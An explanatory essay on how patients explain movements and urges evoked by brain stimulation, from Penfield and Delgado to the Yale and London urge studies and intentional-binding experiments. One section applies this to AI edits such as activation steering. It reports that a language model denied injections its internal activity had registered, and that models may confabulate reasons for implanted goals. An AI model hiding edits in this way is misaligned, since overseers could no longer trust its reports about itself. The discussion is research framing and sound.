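# How people explain actions and urges caused by brain stimulation, and what this predicts about edited AI systems

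## What the experiments do and what patients are asked

Direct electrical stimulation passes a small current into brain tissue through electrodes on its surface or inside it. Neurosurgeons use it to find out what a patch of brain does before they decide whether to remove it. Depending on where the electrodes sit, an arm may jerk, speech may stop, or the patient may feel tingling, fear or an urge to move. Many patients are awake and tell the team what it was like. These reports interest psychologists and philosophers because the team knows when and where the current flowed, so they can check a patient's explanation against much of the real cause, which is rarely possible with ordinary actions.

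The method dates from 1874, when Roberts Bartholow, a physician in Cincinnati, put electrodes into the exposed brain of a woman with a tumour that had eaten through her skull. Her arm and leg shot forward. Reviewers still disagree about where he put the electrodes. Grande, Ihnen and Arya (2020), in *Electrical Stimulation Mapping of Brain Function*, favour the supplementary motor area, near the top of the brain, while Aaronson, Martinez Del Campo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation*, favour a parietal site further back. By 1909 the American surgeon Harvey Cushing was stimulating conscious patients during operations. The technique Wilder Penfield later developed in Montreal, which uses 50 to 60 pulses a second for one to four seconds, is still standard.

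### Why the patients are awake

Krug, Salzman and Waddell (2015) note in *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity* that experiments that open a person's skull to study the will are possible only when the patient has a clinical need. Most of the reports come from patients receiving one of two kinds of treatment.

One use of brain stimulation is in tumour surgery. Removing more of a brain tumour tends to lengthen survival, but the surgeon must not cut tissue that the patient needs for moving, speaking or thinking. Scans taken beforehand help to locate that tissue, but they are sometimes wrong. In *Advances in Preoperative and Intraoperative Technologies for Safe Resection of Gliomas*, Vintimilla Rivadeneira and Leon-Rojas (2025) recommend that surgeons follow the stimulation test when it disagrees with a scan. For the test, the team opens the skull, wakes the patient and touches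 the brain with a two-pronged probe. *Motor Deficits After Insular Glioma Surgery* describes a routine in which the surgeon applies a current of 1 milliamp (mA, a thousandth of an ampere) for three seconds, then raises it by half a milliamp at a time until a muscle contracts or speech stops. The surgeon uses that lowest effective current for the rest of the operation. When only movement is at stake, some surgeons, including Aaronson and colleagues, prefer to keep the patient asleep, so the patient cannot report on the stimulation.

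The other setting is the epilepsy ward. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgery may help if doctors can find where the seizures start. If scans and scalp recordings give conflicting locations, surgeons implant electrodes and wait days, sometimes into a second week, for seizures to occur. They may lay a flexible sheet of metal discs on the surface of the brain, which requires a large opening in the skull, or slide thin probes deep into the tissue through small drilled holes. The electrodes can deliver current as well as record brain activity. The patient is sitting up in bed and the sessions last for hours, so the team can repeat a stimulation, vary its strength and slip in trials with no current. The better-controlled reports therefore tend to come from epilepsy patients.

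The drawback is that doctors place the electrodes only where they suspect disease. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) argue that results from such patients still hold for other people, partly because most of the tissue they stimulated looked normal on scans and lay outside the zone where seizures began. Healthy volunteers can take part in experiments that use transcranial magnetic stimulation, a related method that needs no surgery. A coil held against the scalp sends brief magnetic pulses through the skull, which drive current in the cortex beneath. The pulses do not easily reach areas far from the scalp.

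### One trial

Each trial stimulates one site, usually by running current between two neighbouring contacts. Grande and colleagues consider three to five seconds a reasonable duration. They write that clinicians usually begin at 0.5 to 2 mA and increase the current in steps of 0.5 to 1 mA until the patient responds, the recording shows abnormal activity or the machine reaches its limit. The maximum has been 10 to 20 mA for surface electrodes and 3 to 8 mA for deep ones. The current acts mostly on axons, the long fibres that carry signals between nerve cells, so a movement or feeling that follows stimulation of one area may depend on another area some distance away.

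In *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex*, Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues (2018), at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London, had patients describe after each stimulation anything they had noticed in their movements, sensations or thoughts. The team tested them at rest and while they tapped their fingers, counted or read aloud. Parvizi and colleagues, at Stanford, told participants to report any experience. These are good open prompts, but neither asks who moved the arm, so a patient can answer "my arm went up" without saying who moved it. Much of the evidence on authorship therefore consists of remarks that patients volunteered or answers to follow-up questions. The wording of a follow-up can steer the answer. For example, "Why did you lift your arm?" assumes that the patient lifted it.

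Patients who expect something to happen may imagine that it has, so researchers also run sham trials, in which staff act as if they are stimulating the brain but no current flows. Parvizi and colleagues set their equipment silently and kept everyone out of the patient's line of sight, so that no one's expression could reveal whether the current was on. They accepted a report only if it came with real current and never with sham, came again when they repeated the stimulation, and grew stronger as the current did. Using the same rules in the same laboratory, Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, found that patients reported something on only 3 of 1,837 sham trials. Pure suggestion seems to be rare, at least under these conditions. Sham trials are less useful for judging the explanation a patient gives for a real effect.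 According to Lyu and colleagues, earlier studies of the cingulate cortex did not apply this set of checks, so older cases call for more caution.

Doctors also watch the brain recording for afterdischarges, rhythmic runs of abnormal spikes that continue after the current stops. They are common. Grande and colleagues cite two series with surface electrodes in which 12% and 14% of stimulations set them off, and report 32% to 43% with deep electrodes at their own hospital. The medical risk is that afterdischarges can grow into a seizure. They also make a patient's report harder to interpret. In one of the surface series, 65% of afterdischarges involved contacts beyond the stimulated pair. If the patient laughs or feels an urge during one, nobody can say whether the current or the afterdischarge caused it, or which part of the brain was responsible. Trevisi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues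 left such trials out. The same reasoning applies in the operating theatre, where *Surgical Treatment of Brain Tumor-Related Epilepsy* advises surgeons to record from the brain surface while they stimulate.

### The areas

Six structures come up again and again in studies of stimulated action.

| Structure | Where it lies | What it does, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Primary motor cortex | A strip in front of the central sulcus, the groove that runs down each side of the brain from the top | Sends commands to the spinal cord and muscles, mostly for the opposite side of the body |
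| Premotor cortex | On the outer surface, in front of the primary motor strip | Helps to prepare and order movements |
| Supplementary motor area | On the inner face of each half of the brain, in front of the primary motor strip | Takes part in starting and ordering movements and in forming the intention to move |
| Inferior parietal cortex | Towards the back, above and behind the ear | Represents actions and intentions to act |
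| Cingulate cortex | On the inner face, below the supplementary motor area | Has a part in movement, bodily feeling and emotion |
| Corpus callosum | Under the cingulate cortex, in the middle of the brain | Connects the two halves of the brain |

The corpus callosum is a thick band of fibres with no cortex of its own. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop seizures from spreading, and a person who has had this operation is called a split-brain patient.

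The division of labour between brain areas is less neat than the table shows, and no single area is the seat of the will. Aaronson and colleagues treat the primary motor cortex as the place where an intention turns into muscle activity, and the premotor, supplementary motor and some parietal areas as sources of intention and planning, but they warn against reading this as a strict hierarchy. *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* calls the inferior parietal lobules critical nodes for representing actions and intentions. Grande and colleagues list swaying sensations, movements, urges to move, laughter, anxiety and blushing as effects of stimulating the front part of the cingulate cortex. *The Brain in (Willed) Action* reports that when healthy people form an intention in a scanner, activity appears in the supplementary motor area, the cingulate, the parietal lobules, the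 insula (a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain) and the cerebellum.

Stimulation can also stop a movement. This is visible only if the patient is already moving, so stimulating the same site in a patient who is lying still appears to do nothing.

### Five answers about one arm

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* describes it as a feeling of authorship that distinguishes one's own actions from those of others. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* divides it into an immediate feeling of control that comes with moving and a later judgement, which beliefs and circumstances can sway. Self-attribution is a judgement of this kind, in which a person concludes that an action, urge or goal came from herself. Theories differ on whether such judgements rest mainly on a match between the predicted and felt results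 of a movement (the comparator account) or on cues such as a prior thought (the inference account). Stimulation studies record only the judgement, so researchers have to infer the feeling.

In a hypothetical case, a surgeon sends 4 mA of current into a woman's brain for two seconds, and her left arm rises from the bed. She could not see the switch. What does she say about the movement?

When stimulation raises her arm, a patient may say "you did that". This is disowning, which means she reports that the movement happened but attributes it to someone or something else. She may still accept that the arm is hers while denying that she raised it.

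"Something made me want to" is a stranger answer. The woman is reporting an urge to act, which a person may or may not regard as her own wish. She felt the urge but attributes it to something other than herself. An urge can also come without any movement, and then the patient's report is the only evidence of it. Such cases are rare in clinical mapping. Trevisi and colleagues, who classified them as "other", found two in 452 stimulations.

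A patient who says "I wanted to" is reporting an intention, meaning a felt wish or decision to act that she regards as her own. The research literature does not consistently distinguish intentions from urges. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, people noted when they felt an "urge to move", and *Action fluency and conscious intention* treats that moment as the time of conscious intention. *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* reserves "urge" for a want that the person can no longer veto. *The Brain in (Willed) Action* counts an action as intentional only if nothing external triggered it, which excludes every stimulated movement, even one that felt willed. Self-attribution depends on whether the patient regards the wish as her own, so it has to be judged from her words rather than from the label in a paper's summary.

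Or she says "I did it because my shoulder was stiff". Now she has claimed the act and added a cause. If her shoulder was fine and she thought of the reason only when asked, she is confabulating, which means sincerely giving a false explanation without being aware that she invented it. Confabulation differs from lying because it is sincere. Philosophers disagree about whether the explanation has to be false. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) requires only that it lack proper grounds, since a person without access to the evidence might be right by luck, though she grants that most confabulated explanations are also false.

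Bortolotti also observes that people who confabulate can be right about their own state of mind. Our patient may have wanted to lift her arm and been wrong only about what caused the desire. Or the current may have made her shoulder feel stiff, and she stretched it for that reason. Her explanation would then be correct but incomplete. To show that a reason is confabulated, we need evidence that it played no part in the act, and a record of the current does not always provide it.

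The last answer is "nothing happened". If she said this with her arm in the air, it would mean she hadn't noticed her own movement. This is possible in principle because, as *Modulation of Motor Awareness* points out, awareness of moving is separate from awareness of wanting to move, and a patient could lack either. Usually, though, the answer is true. Lyu and colleagues stimulated 660 sites in and around the cingulate cortex, and little more than a third produced any report. A camera or electrodes on the muscles can distinguish an unnoticed movement from no movement.

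### The question for AI systems

A similar question applies to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. An edit is any change that someone makes to such a model from outside. It may change the weights, the numbers set during training that hold what the model has learned. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) used extra training to install self-descriptions in models, which altered the preferences they stated about being modified or replaced. An edit may also change the model's internal activity while it runs, as in concept injection (also called activation steering), which adds the pattern of activity that represents a concept. Or it may be a prefill, text that someone else writes into the model's side of a conversation as if the model had said it. In all these cases a person knows what the edit was, much as the surgeon knows when the current flowed, and can compare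 it with the model's account. People already ask models why they did what they did. If a model takes an implanted goal for its own, or makes up a reason for it, its answer will hide the edit from anyone relying on it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that conversation alone cannot distinguish real introspection from confabulation. A model's denial that it was edited is weak evidence too. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, studied a model that by default denied injections that its internal activity had registered. Whether a model treats an edit as its own is a question about what it reports and how it then behaves, so one can study it without assuming that the model feels anything.

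## Movements that patients disown

When a surgeon stimulates the primary motor cortex, patients usually notice the resulting movement but deny making it. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, write that these patients may feel the movement as imposed from outside. The classic reports come from Wilder Penfield, who aimed to map which functions different parts of the brain serve (encyclopedia entry *Penfield, Wilder Graves*).

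### What Penfield's patients said

In a widely quoted passage from *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), published near the end of his life, Penfield recalled that he had often asked patients about a hand movement he had just caused. He said they invariably answered, "I didn't do that. You did." When the current made them cry out, he wrote, they told him that he had pulled the sound out of them. This is a surgeon's summary of conversations spread over decades. Penfield does not report how many patients he asked or any fixed wording for the question, so we cannot calculate a rate or judge whether the question was leading.

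Penfield had published systematic data earlier, but on a different question. His 1937 paper with Edwin Boldrey drew on stimulation of 126 patients, as Marco Catani recounts in a reanalysis eighty years later. Penfield and Boldrey wanted to map which points on the cortex produce movement or tingling in which parts of the body, and such a map does not depend on who patients think caused the movement.

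The surviving remarks of individual patients vary more than "invariably" implies. Psych Web's *Brain Stimulation*, a textbook chapter, quotes a woman who told Penfield "my leg moved itself". She too disowned the movement, but she attributed it to her leg rather than to the surgeon. This difference matters for any theory of how patients explain such movements, because saying "you did" requires knowing about the surgeon, while a patient can say that her leg moved itself just by noticing that she gave it no command. The same chapter reports that some patients could suppress an evoked movement while others had no control over it.

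### The argument for a separate mind

Penfield thought that observations like these bore on what a person is. In a 1970 lecture in Munich, published as *The electrode, the brain and the mind* (1972), he said that scientists should reserve judgement on the ultimate nature of things, and that meanwhile they must talk of mind and brain as two things because they have no other vocabulary. But he believed that the mind had its own mechanism in the brain. In his account, an electrode on what he called the interpretive cortex, largely in the temporal lobe at the side of the brain, could activate that mechanism from a distance while the patient stayed conscious. An epileptic discharge in the grey matter at the centre of the brain could arrest it, and the patient then lost consciousness and carried on as an automaton. *The Pavlovian interpretation of speech and aphasia* traces this idea to his "centrencephalic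 integrating system", a two-way pathway between the cortex and the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) that he considered the basis of consciousness and willed behaviour.

By 1975 Penfield had come to find an explanation of a person that included a mind easier to accept than one based on the brain alone. One reason was that patients could observe what the current did to them. Psych Web describes a young man who heard friends laughing in South Africa when Penfield stimulated his right temporal lobe. It seemed to him that he was at home with his cousins, yet he answered "Yes, Doctor!" as it happened and could discuss his astonishment afterwards. The other reason was that Penfield knew of no place in the cortex where current would make a patient believe or decide anything.

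The argument is roughly that current in the cortex can produce movements, sensations and experiences that feel like memories, so if the cortex also produced decisions, current in the right place should occasionally produce one. In all those operations it never did, so decisions probably come from something other than the cortex, and perhaps from something other than the brain. Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon who defends the soul, takes this further in Mind Matters (2020). He argues that because Penfield never made anyone do calculus or think of justice, abstract thought does not come from the brain. Egnor presents this as Penfield's own conclusion, but the Munich lecture is much more guarded.

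The electrode's location limits what these patients' reports can show about where decisions are made. The motor cortex lies near the output end of the motor system. José Delgado, a physiologist who implanted electrodes in animals and patients and was not a dualist, compared it in *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969) to a keyboard that can play the muscles but needs direction from other parts of the brain. If he was right, stimulating the motor cortex will move a hand without involving whatever normally chooses the movement, and the patient will truthfully report that she didn't choose it. Similarly, a person whose knee jerks under a doctor's hammer doesn't think she kicked, and nobody treats that as evidence about where she makes her decisions.

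This reply covers the motor strip but not the rest of the cortex, where Penfield's stimulation also produced no decisions. In Discover's *We Really Are Sorry, But Your Soul is Still Dead*, the blogger Neuroskeptic argues that a decision may depend on a pattern of activity across a wide area, which one electrode cannot reproduce. Similarly, hammering one piano key produces only an annoying noise, but that doesn't mean a concerto needs magic. Neuroskeptic cites a brain-scanning experiment in which volunteers secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. The researchers could predict the choice, better than chance though imperfectly, from activity spread over the medial prefrontal cortex, but not from any single point.

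A reader of Egnor's made much the same objection, adding that Penfield evoked complex memories in only about 5% of cases. Egnor answered in Mind Matters (2025) that 1,100 operations of eight hours each, at two stimulations a minute, come to about 1.1 million stimulations. The figure looks far too high, since it includes the time Penfield spent opening the skull, removing tissue and closing up again. In 2020 Egnor had estimated "hundreds of thousands". A larger number doesn't help his argument much anyway, because if one electrode is the wrong kind of tool for starting a decision, more attempts with it will also fail.

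There is also evidence against the "never". Psych Web lists "forced thoughts" among the effects Penfield himself recorded, including a patient's feeling of having told somebody to do something. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* reports that later surgeons stimulated the parietal cortex and patients spoke of "will" and "desire". Some of them believed they had moved when they had not. A dualist can fairly reply that a feeling of will is not an act of will, but by the same reasoning, patients' feeling that they did not will a hand movement is weak evidence for dualism.

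The patient's remark "you did" is consistent with both views of the mind. On Penfield's view, an immaterial mind watches the hand move and knows it did not order the movement. If the brain does everything, the patient gives the same answer because the areas that plan and monitor movement were not involved in starting this one. The remark is good evidence that people can detect some movements they did not initiate, but it does not show what detects them.

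### Trying to hold the hand still

Penfield's patients mostly let the movement happen, but Delgado describes a man who tried to stop it. Five seconds of current through electrodes in his left parietal cortex closed his right hand, starting with the first two fingers, and held it in a fist until the current stopped. The man was not frightened and went on talking. He knew that the hand had moved involuntarily, but he mentioned that his arm felt "weak and dizzy" only when questioned. Delgado then warned him that another stimulation was coming and asked him to keep his fingers straight. He couldn't, and said, "I guess, Doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will."

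Delgado placed the control of movement mainly in the parietal lobe, but anatomists now place the primary motor strip just in front of it. The electrode may therefore have been on or near that strip, which would explain why the man felt no wish to close his hand, unlike the parietal patients who spoke of desire.

His remark fairly describes what Delgado saw in animals, where evoked and voluntary movements competed and the stronger one won. In one cat, 1.2 milliamps to the motor cortex barely lifted a hind leg, 1.5 raised it about four centimetres and 1.8 bent it completely. But 1.2 milliamps had no effect while the cat was walking, and even 1.5 had none while it was jumping off a table to reach food, so it landed well. At 2 milliamps the leg bent in mid-jump and the cat landed badly. So whether a person can resist an evoked movement probably depends on the strength of the current and on what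 else he is doing, and the fist is evidence about only one man at one setting. Delgado also noticed that a cat would struggle if he held its leg still during stimulation, and he inferred that the current had produced a desire to move. Perhaps it had, but the cat could not report a desire, and it may have struggled because he was gripping its leg.

Rahman, Murray and colleagues (2022) tested 23 epilepsy patients in Sydney who had deep electrodes in the cingulate cortex (*Investigating the Precise Localization of the Grasping Action in the Mid-Cingulate Cortex*). In five of them, stimulating a small region in the middle of the cingulate made the opposite hand grasp. When the team touched the palm, brushed the skin between thumb and forefinger, drew a finger away from the hand, or held up a finger or a pen, the patient would seize the object and not let go. If it was out of reach, the patient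 would sit up to get it. Two of the five also grasped without any such prompt, groping for the bedsheet or their own clothes.

This grasping was quite different from a twitch. It started about three seconds after the current began at 6 milliamps and about one second after at 9 milliamps, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Three of the patients grasped only when there was something to see or feel. The current seems to have made the hand ready to grasp, while the target depended on what was nearby.

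Once Rahman and colleagues had found a current that worked reliably, they told patients not to grab. Three men, aged 39, 22 and 25, held back after repeated prompting, but only when the sight of the finger or pen triggered the grasp. The paper lists no patient who held back a grasp triggered by touch. There is no record of the other two patients holding back at all. They were a 30-year-old man and the woman who was the first case, whom the team examined before they had a full protocol. The 39-year-old's result is hard to generalise from because he had a shrunken right hemisphere and mild difficulty with skilled movements of his left hand, the one that grasped.

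While they held back, the three men reported a persistent urge to grab the target, and their fingers and wrists made small irregular movements. When the team asked about these movements, the men said that their "hand wanted to move" and that they had managed to resist it.

The men probably felt a pull towards the pen but did not regard it as their own wish, so they attributed the wanting to the hand and the resisting to themselves. If so, they disowned an urge as well as a movement. The phrase may instead have been a figure of speech for involuntary twitching, in the way people say that a car wants to pull to the left, but the men also reported an urge aimed at a particular object, which they would not need to mention to describe a twitch. Rahman and colleagues were looking for the site of grasping and do not report asking whose urge it was, so this remains an interpretation of a few words.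 Still, the phrase is the clearest sign in these cases that a patient can disown a movement while feeling some pull to make it.

### A measure in milliseconds

All of this evidence consists of things patients said. Researchers have looked for a measure that does not depend on how people describe an action, and the best known comes from a study of healthy volunteers. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, had nine people watch a clock hand that circled every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks of trials they pressed a key with the right index finger whenever they liked. In others a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made the right hand twitch. In a sham condition the pulse was aimed seven centimetres further back, where it made a click but caused no movement. Each time, the volunteers reported where the clock hand had been when the press, twitch or click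 occurred.

In some trials, a tone followed the press, the twitch or the click by a quarter of a second. Haggard and colleagues compared the judged time of each event in these trials with its judged time when it occurred alone. Subtracting one time from the other removes any constant error in reading the clock. The last column below is the difference between the two average shifts.

| What came before the tone | Shift in its judged time | Shift in the judged time of the tone | Change in the judged gap |
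|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Twitch from a magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Sham pulse (click only) | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

People perceived the key press and the tone as closer together in time when they pressed the key themselves, and as further apart when the magnet moved their hand. Haggard and colleagues called the first effect intentional binding. They speculated that the second occurs because the brain separates events that the person cannot plausibly have caused, and that this may be what repudiating an action feels like from the inside. If so, the effect would be related to the experience patients report when they say "you did". Tsakiris and Haggard (2003), in *Awareness of somatic events associated with a voluntary action*, replaced the tone with a magnetically evoked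 finger twitch and again found that people perceived a voluntary action and its effect as closer together.

The effect is small compared with the variation in each volunteer's judgements, which typically scattered by 57 to 89 milliseconds around their average. The method therefore needs many trials and cannot show whether someone felt responsible for one particular movement. The effect also depends on timing. In a second experiment with twelve new volunteers, a tone that always came 250 milliseconds after the key press seemed to come 97 milliseconds earlier than it did, but the shift was only 11 milliseconds when the delay was 650 milliseconds. When the delay varied unpredictably from trial to trial, the shift for the 250-millisecond delay fell to 32 milliseconds.

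Doubts about what the shift measures have grown since. Haggard himself, writing with Bonicalzi, concedes that a person could show strong binding and still report little control. Many things besides agency alter the sense of time, and some experiments have found a similar pattern when one physical event causes another without anyone intending it. But Bonicalzi and Haggard also point out that binding changes with conditions that should affect agency, such as whether the person has several options or is obeying orders.

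A newer experiment casts some doubt on the 2002 pattern. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) tested 48 people, producing involuntary presses with a current on the forearm that bent a finger onto a switch. The tone seemed to come 86 milliseconds early after a voluntary press, 57 after an involuntary one and 72 after a sham current that moved nothing. Haggard and colleagues had found that the tone seemed late after an involuntary movement and hardly shifted after a sham.

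According to Nagai and colleagues, voluntary and involuntary presses differed in the judged time of the press itself. It moved 36 milliseconds later when people pressed voluntarily and 13 milliseconds later when the current caused the press, and only the voluntary shift was statistically significant. But the p-values were 0.029 and 0.050, and having one on each side of the usual threshold doesn't show that the two shifts differ. The current also stimulated a muscle rather than the brain, and the involuntary press worked the same switch as the voluntary one, which may have encouraged people to link it to the tone. Even so, the judged time of the tone shifted after a sham current, so it is hard to treat that shift as a sign of authorship. Binding may well be related to agency, but it cannot yet be used to check what a patient says.

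### No wish and a known cause

Penfield's patients and Delgado's man noticed the movement, had no wish to make it and knew that a doctor was stimulating them. The Sydney patients also noticed their hands moving and knew about the current, though they felt a pull towards the pen. Because these conditions occur together, the reports don't show which of them leads a patient to disown a movement. A woman who says "you did that" may be judging from the absence of any wish, or she may be reasoning that a surgeon with an electrode is the likeliest cause. To separate the two explanations, a team would have to evoke the movement without letting her know that the current was on, and then ask her who moved the hand. Knowing about the electrodes is evidently not enough to make a patient disown a movement, since another of Delgado's patients, stimulated in a different part of the brain, believed he had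 turned his head himself when the stimulation had caused it.

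## Urges, intentions and false beliefs about moving

The patients in Sydney felt a pull towards the pen while their fingers were already twitching. In 1991 a team at Yale described patients who felt an urge to move an arm or leg that lay still, and the team knew of no earlier report of this. Writers on voluntary action have often cited the finding since, and some have added details that the patients did not report.

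### Urges to move a still limb

In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) investigated whether the supplementary motor area contains a map of the body, as the primary motor cortex does. They placed flexible strips of metal contacts between the two halves of the brain in 13 patients with epilepsy. Over the following days, they passed current between neighbouring contacts for up to five seconds while the patient named pictures on cards. They raised the current in steps of 0.5 or 1 mA to a maximum of 10 mA and discarded any response that came with an afterdischarge (abnormal electrical activity that continues after the stimulation stops).

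The team stimulated 299 sites and got a response at 129. At 81 of these the patient visibly moved, often slowly and with several joints at once. The sites formed a map of the body, with the legs at the back and the face at the front. At 39 sites patients reported a feeling. At 18 of those, the feeling was tingling, numbness or, rarely, warmth or mild pain. At six, in three patients, it was a sense of movement without any movement. One patient said "I feel my arm is moving" while the staff saw that the arm was still. At the remaining 15, in four patients, it was an urge to move or a sense that a movement was about to happen.

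The fullest record comes from patient 12, a 30-year-old woman with 32 electrode contacts on the inner surface of her left hemisphere. Eight of the 15 urge sites appear to be hers, if we count a "need" to do something and a movement that "was about to occur". So about half of this much-cited evidence comes from one person. Fried and colleagues list what happened at each of her sites as they turned up the current. Five of the eight show the range of her responses.

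| What she felt | What happened at a higher current |
|---|---|
| "Urge to move right leg inward" (4 mA) | Her right shoulder rotated inward (5 mA) |
| "Urge to move right thumb and index finger" (5 mA) | Her hand moved slightly, then her shoulder rotated inward (5.5 mA); only her shoulder rotated (6 mA) |
| A "need to do something with right hand" (4 mA) | Her palm turned down, her elbow straightened and her arm moved outward, as if to push something away (5 mA) |
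| "Urge to move right arm away" from the midline (5 mA) | Her arm tensed and moved slightly outward (6 mA) |
| "Urge to lift right elbow" (4 mA) | She felt further urges all the way to 10 mA, and her elbow bent slightly at one setting |

In the Yale study, Fried and colleagues note that raising the current did not always produce the movement the patient had felt an urge to make. The movement was often closer to the trunk, and in rare cases it involved a different limb. If an urge were just the start of a movement command, the urge and the movement should match. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021) reports that they did, with the corresponding muscles contracting when the current rose. It describes a natural willed action as a wave of activity in the supplementary motor area, with the urge at the leading edge and the movement at the crest. Some of patient 12's arm urges fit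 this account, but the leg urge does not.

The spread of current could explain the mismatch. The two contacts that gave the leg urge lay between sites where stimulation moved the leg and sites where it moved the arm. Perhaps 4 mA weakly excited some of the cortex that controls the leg, and 5 mA reached enough of the arm area to turn the shoulder. The wave account could then still be right, because the urge and the movement would come from different patches of cortex. The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with that account. She kept feeling urges at the highest current the team used while her arm barely moved, so at least at that site, the urge does not seem to be just a movement command that was too weak.

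The 1991 paper quotes patients on what they felt like moving but does not report whether the urges felt foreign or like their own. National Geographic later described the urges as irrepressible and as going beyond the patients' own will, while *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* called them conscious will. Neither description is in the paper. "Irrepressible" is also hard to reconcile with patient 12, who repeatedly reported an urge to move an arm that stayed still. Fried and colleagues also interpreted the reports when they concluded that the area is "involved in the intention invested in motor activity". The report "urge to move right arm" does not show whether the patient regarded the wish as her own.

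### Two urges in 452 stimulations

Urges were rarer in the London series by Trevisi and colleagues than at Yale, although the London team stimulated much the same region in 38 epilepsy patients. They recorded an urge without movement only twice, in two patients, which is 0.4% of stimulations. At Yale, such urges occurred in four of 13 patients and at 5% of the sites stimulated. (Trevisi and colleagues quote the Yale result as 15 of 129 stimulated sites, but 129 is the number of sites that responded.)

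The choice of sites probably does not explain much of this. In London 55% of stimulations had no effect, and at Yale 57% of sites gave no response, so the London team was not simply testing more unresponsive tissue. Half of the London patients had only deep electrodes, but Grande and colleagues report that deep and surface electrodes give largely consistent maps of movement and sensation. Spacing may have mattered for patient 12. Her contacts were half a centimetre apart, compared with up to a centimetre in other Yale patients, so the team could test many neighbouring points in one small area. If stimulating that area produced urges, she alone would add a lot to the count.

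Current is a more promising explanation. The London team stopped at 7 mA and the Yale team at 10 mA, but a London pulse lasted 500 microseconds and a Yale pulse only 100. At full current, a London pulse therefore carried 3.5 microcoulombs of charge and a Yale pulse carried 1. Charge is only a rough guide to how strongly a pulse excites nerve fibres, because longer pulses use it less efficiently. But the London team was probably still increasing stimulation in coarser steps, since an extra half milliamp added 0.25 microcoulombs to each pulse in London and only 0.05 at Yale.

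The size of the steps matters because the range of currents that produces only an urge seems to be narrow. At six of patient 12's eight sites, she moved clearly within one milliamp of first reporting the urge. A team that raises the current in larger steps could easily go from no effect to a moving arm and miss the urge. The two urges that Trevisi and colleagues found came at an average of 1.5 mA, below the 2.3 mA average for limb and other movements, as expected if urges appear just under the threshold for moving. Fried and colleagues had already given this as a reason earlier surgeons missed them.

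Their other reason was that patients may not think to mention an urge when the staff are watching for movements. This explanation fits London less well, because the team there asked an open question after every stimulation. The Yale paper doesn't report how its questions were worded. Perhaps the Yale staff asked more pointedly after the first patient mentioned an urge, which would have raised the number of urges reported, but nobody can check this now. The London team also counted an urge only if nothing moved. At Yale, this rule would have excluded just one of patient 12's eight sites, where her elbow straightened slightly as she felt the urge.

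Trevisi and colleagues write that some of the most cited work on voluntary action rests on models that rely on evoked urges. They argue that the rarity of the effect, with only two cases, supports critics of those models. That conclusion seems premature. More than half of their stimulations had no effect, although the region is active in a great many scanning studies. They say this is probably because the region is involved in tasks that routine testing leaves out. Testing conditions may also explain why urges were rare, since a person lying in bed with nothing to do may have few half-formed actions for the current to turn into an urge. The London result does show how few patients' reports support the claim that stimulating the supplementary motor area makes patients want to move.

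A wider count helps only a little. Dary, Lenggenhager and colleagues (2023), in *Neural bases of the bodily self as revealed by electrical brain stimulation*, reviewed 42 articles covering 4,680 patients and found 57 effects on the sense of agency, more than half of them from the frontal lobe. They included only articles reporting some disturbance of the bodily self, which inflates the rate, but many teams may never have asked about agency, which would lower it. Their list does not include the London series. They also counted any urge to act as a disturbance of agency, whether or not the patient thought the urge was her own.

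The review suggests that the rate varies a good deal from place to place. In a series that Sun and colleagues published in 2021, stimulating the primary somatosensory cortex, the strip behind the central sulcus that receives touch signals, altered the sense of agency in nine of 33 patients, some of whom reported urges to move. That proportion is much higher than in London, and few people would have expected this area to be a source of the will.

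### "I moved my mouth. I talked."

Patrick Haggard, who ran the key-press experiment with the clock, has complained that ordinary experiments on free choice amount to telling a volunteer "Have free will now!" An electrode can evoke an intention without that instruction. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake for the removal of brain tumours. According to Jarrett's *In search of the conscious will* (2009), they stimulated the parietal cortex in three patients and the premotor cortex in four.

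Stimulating the right lower parietal cortex gave patients a strong wish to move the opposite hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left lower parietal cortex gave them a wish to move their lips and talk. If there were only three parietal patients, one of these findings comes from a single person. In *Found*, Strickland (2009) quotes a 76-year-old man whom a researcher asked whether he had moved. He answered, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." Another patient, quoted in Scientific American's *The Will to Power*, said, "It felt like I wanted to move my foot. Not sure how to explain."

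These remarks are better evidence than most. The researcher asked the older man about moving, so he brought up the desire himself. According to Scientific American, patients made no such comments during sham stimulation. The patients also did not make the movements they talked about.

With a stronger current, patients reported movements that the team found no sign of. A man of 42 exclaimed, "My hand, my hand moved". Another patient first felt a desire to lick his lips, and when the surgeon raised the current he said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" He had said nothing. Electrodes on the patients' muscles detected no activity during these imagined movements. This evidence is firmer than that from the six Yale sites, where Fried and colleagues report only that they saw no movement. A Yale patient who felt her arm moving might have been right, if the contraction was too weak to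 see.

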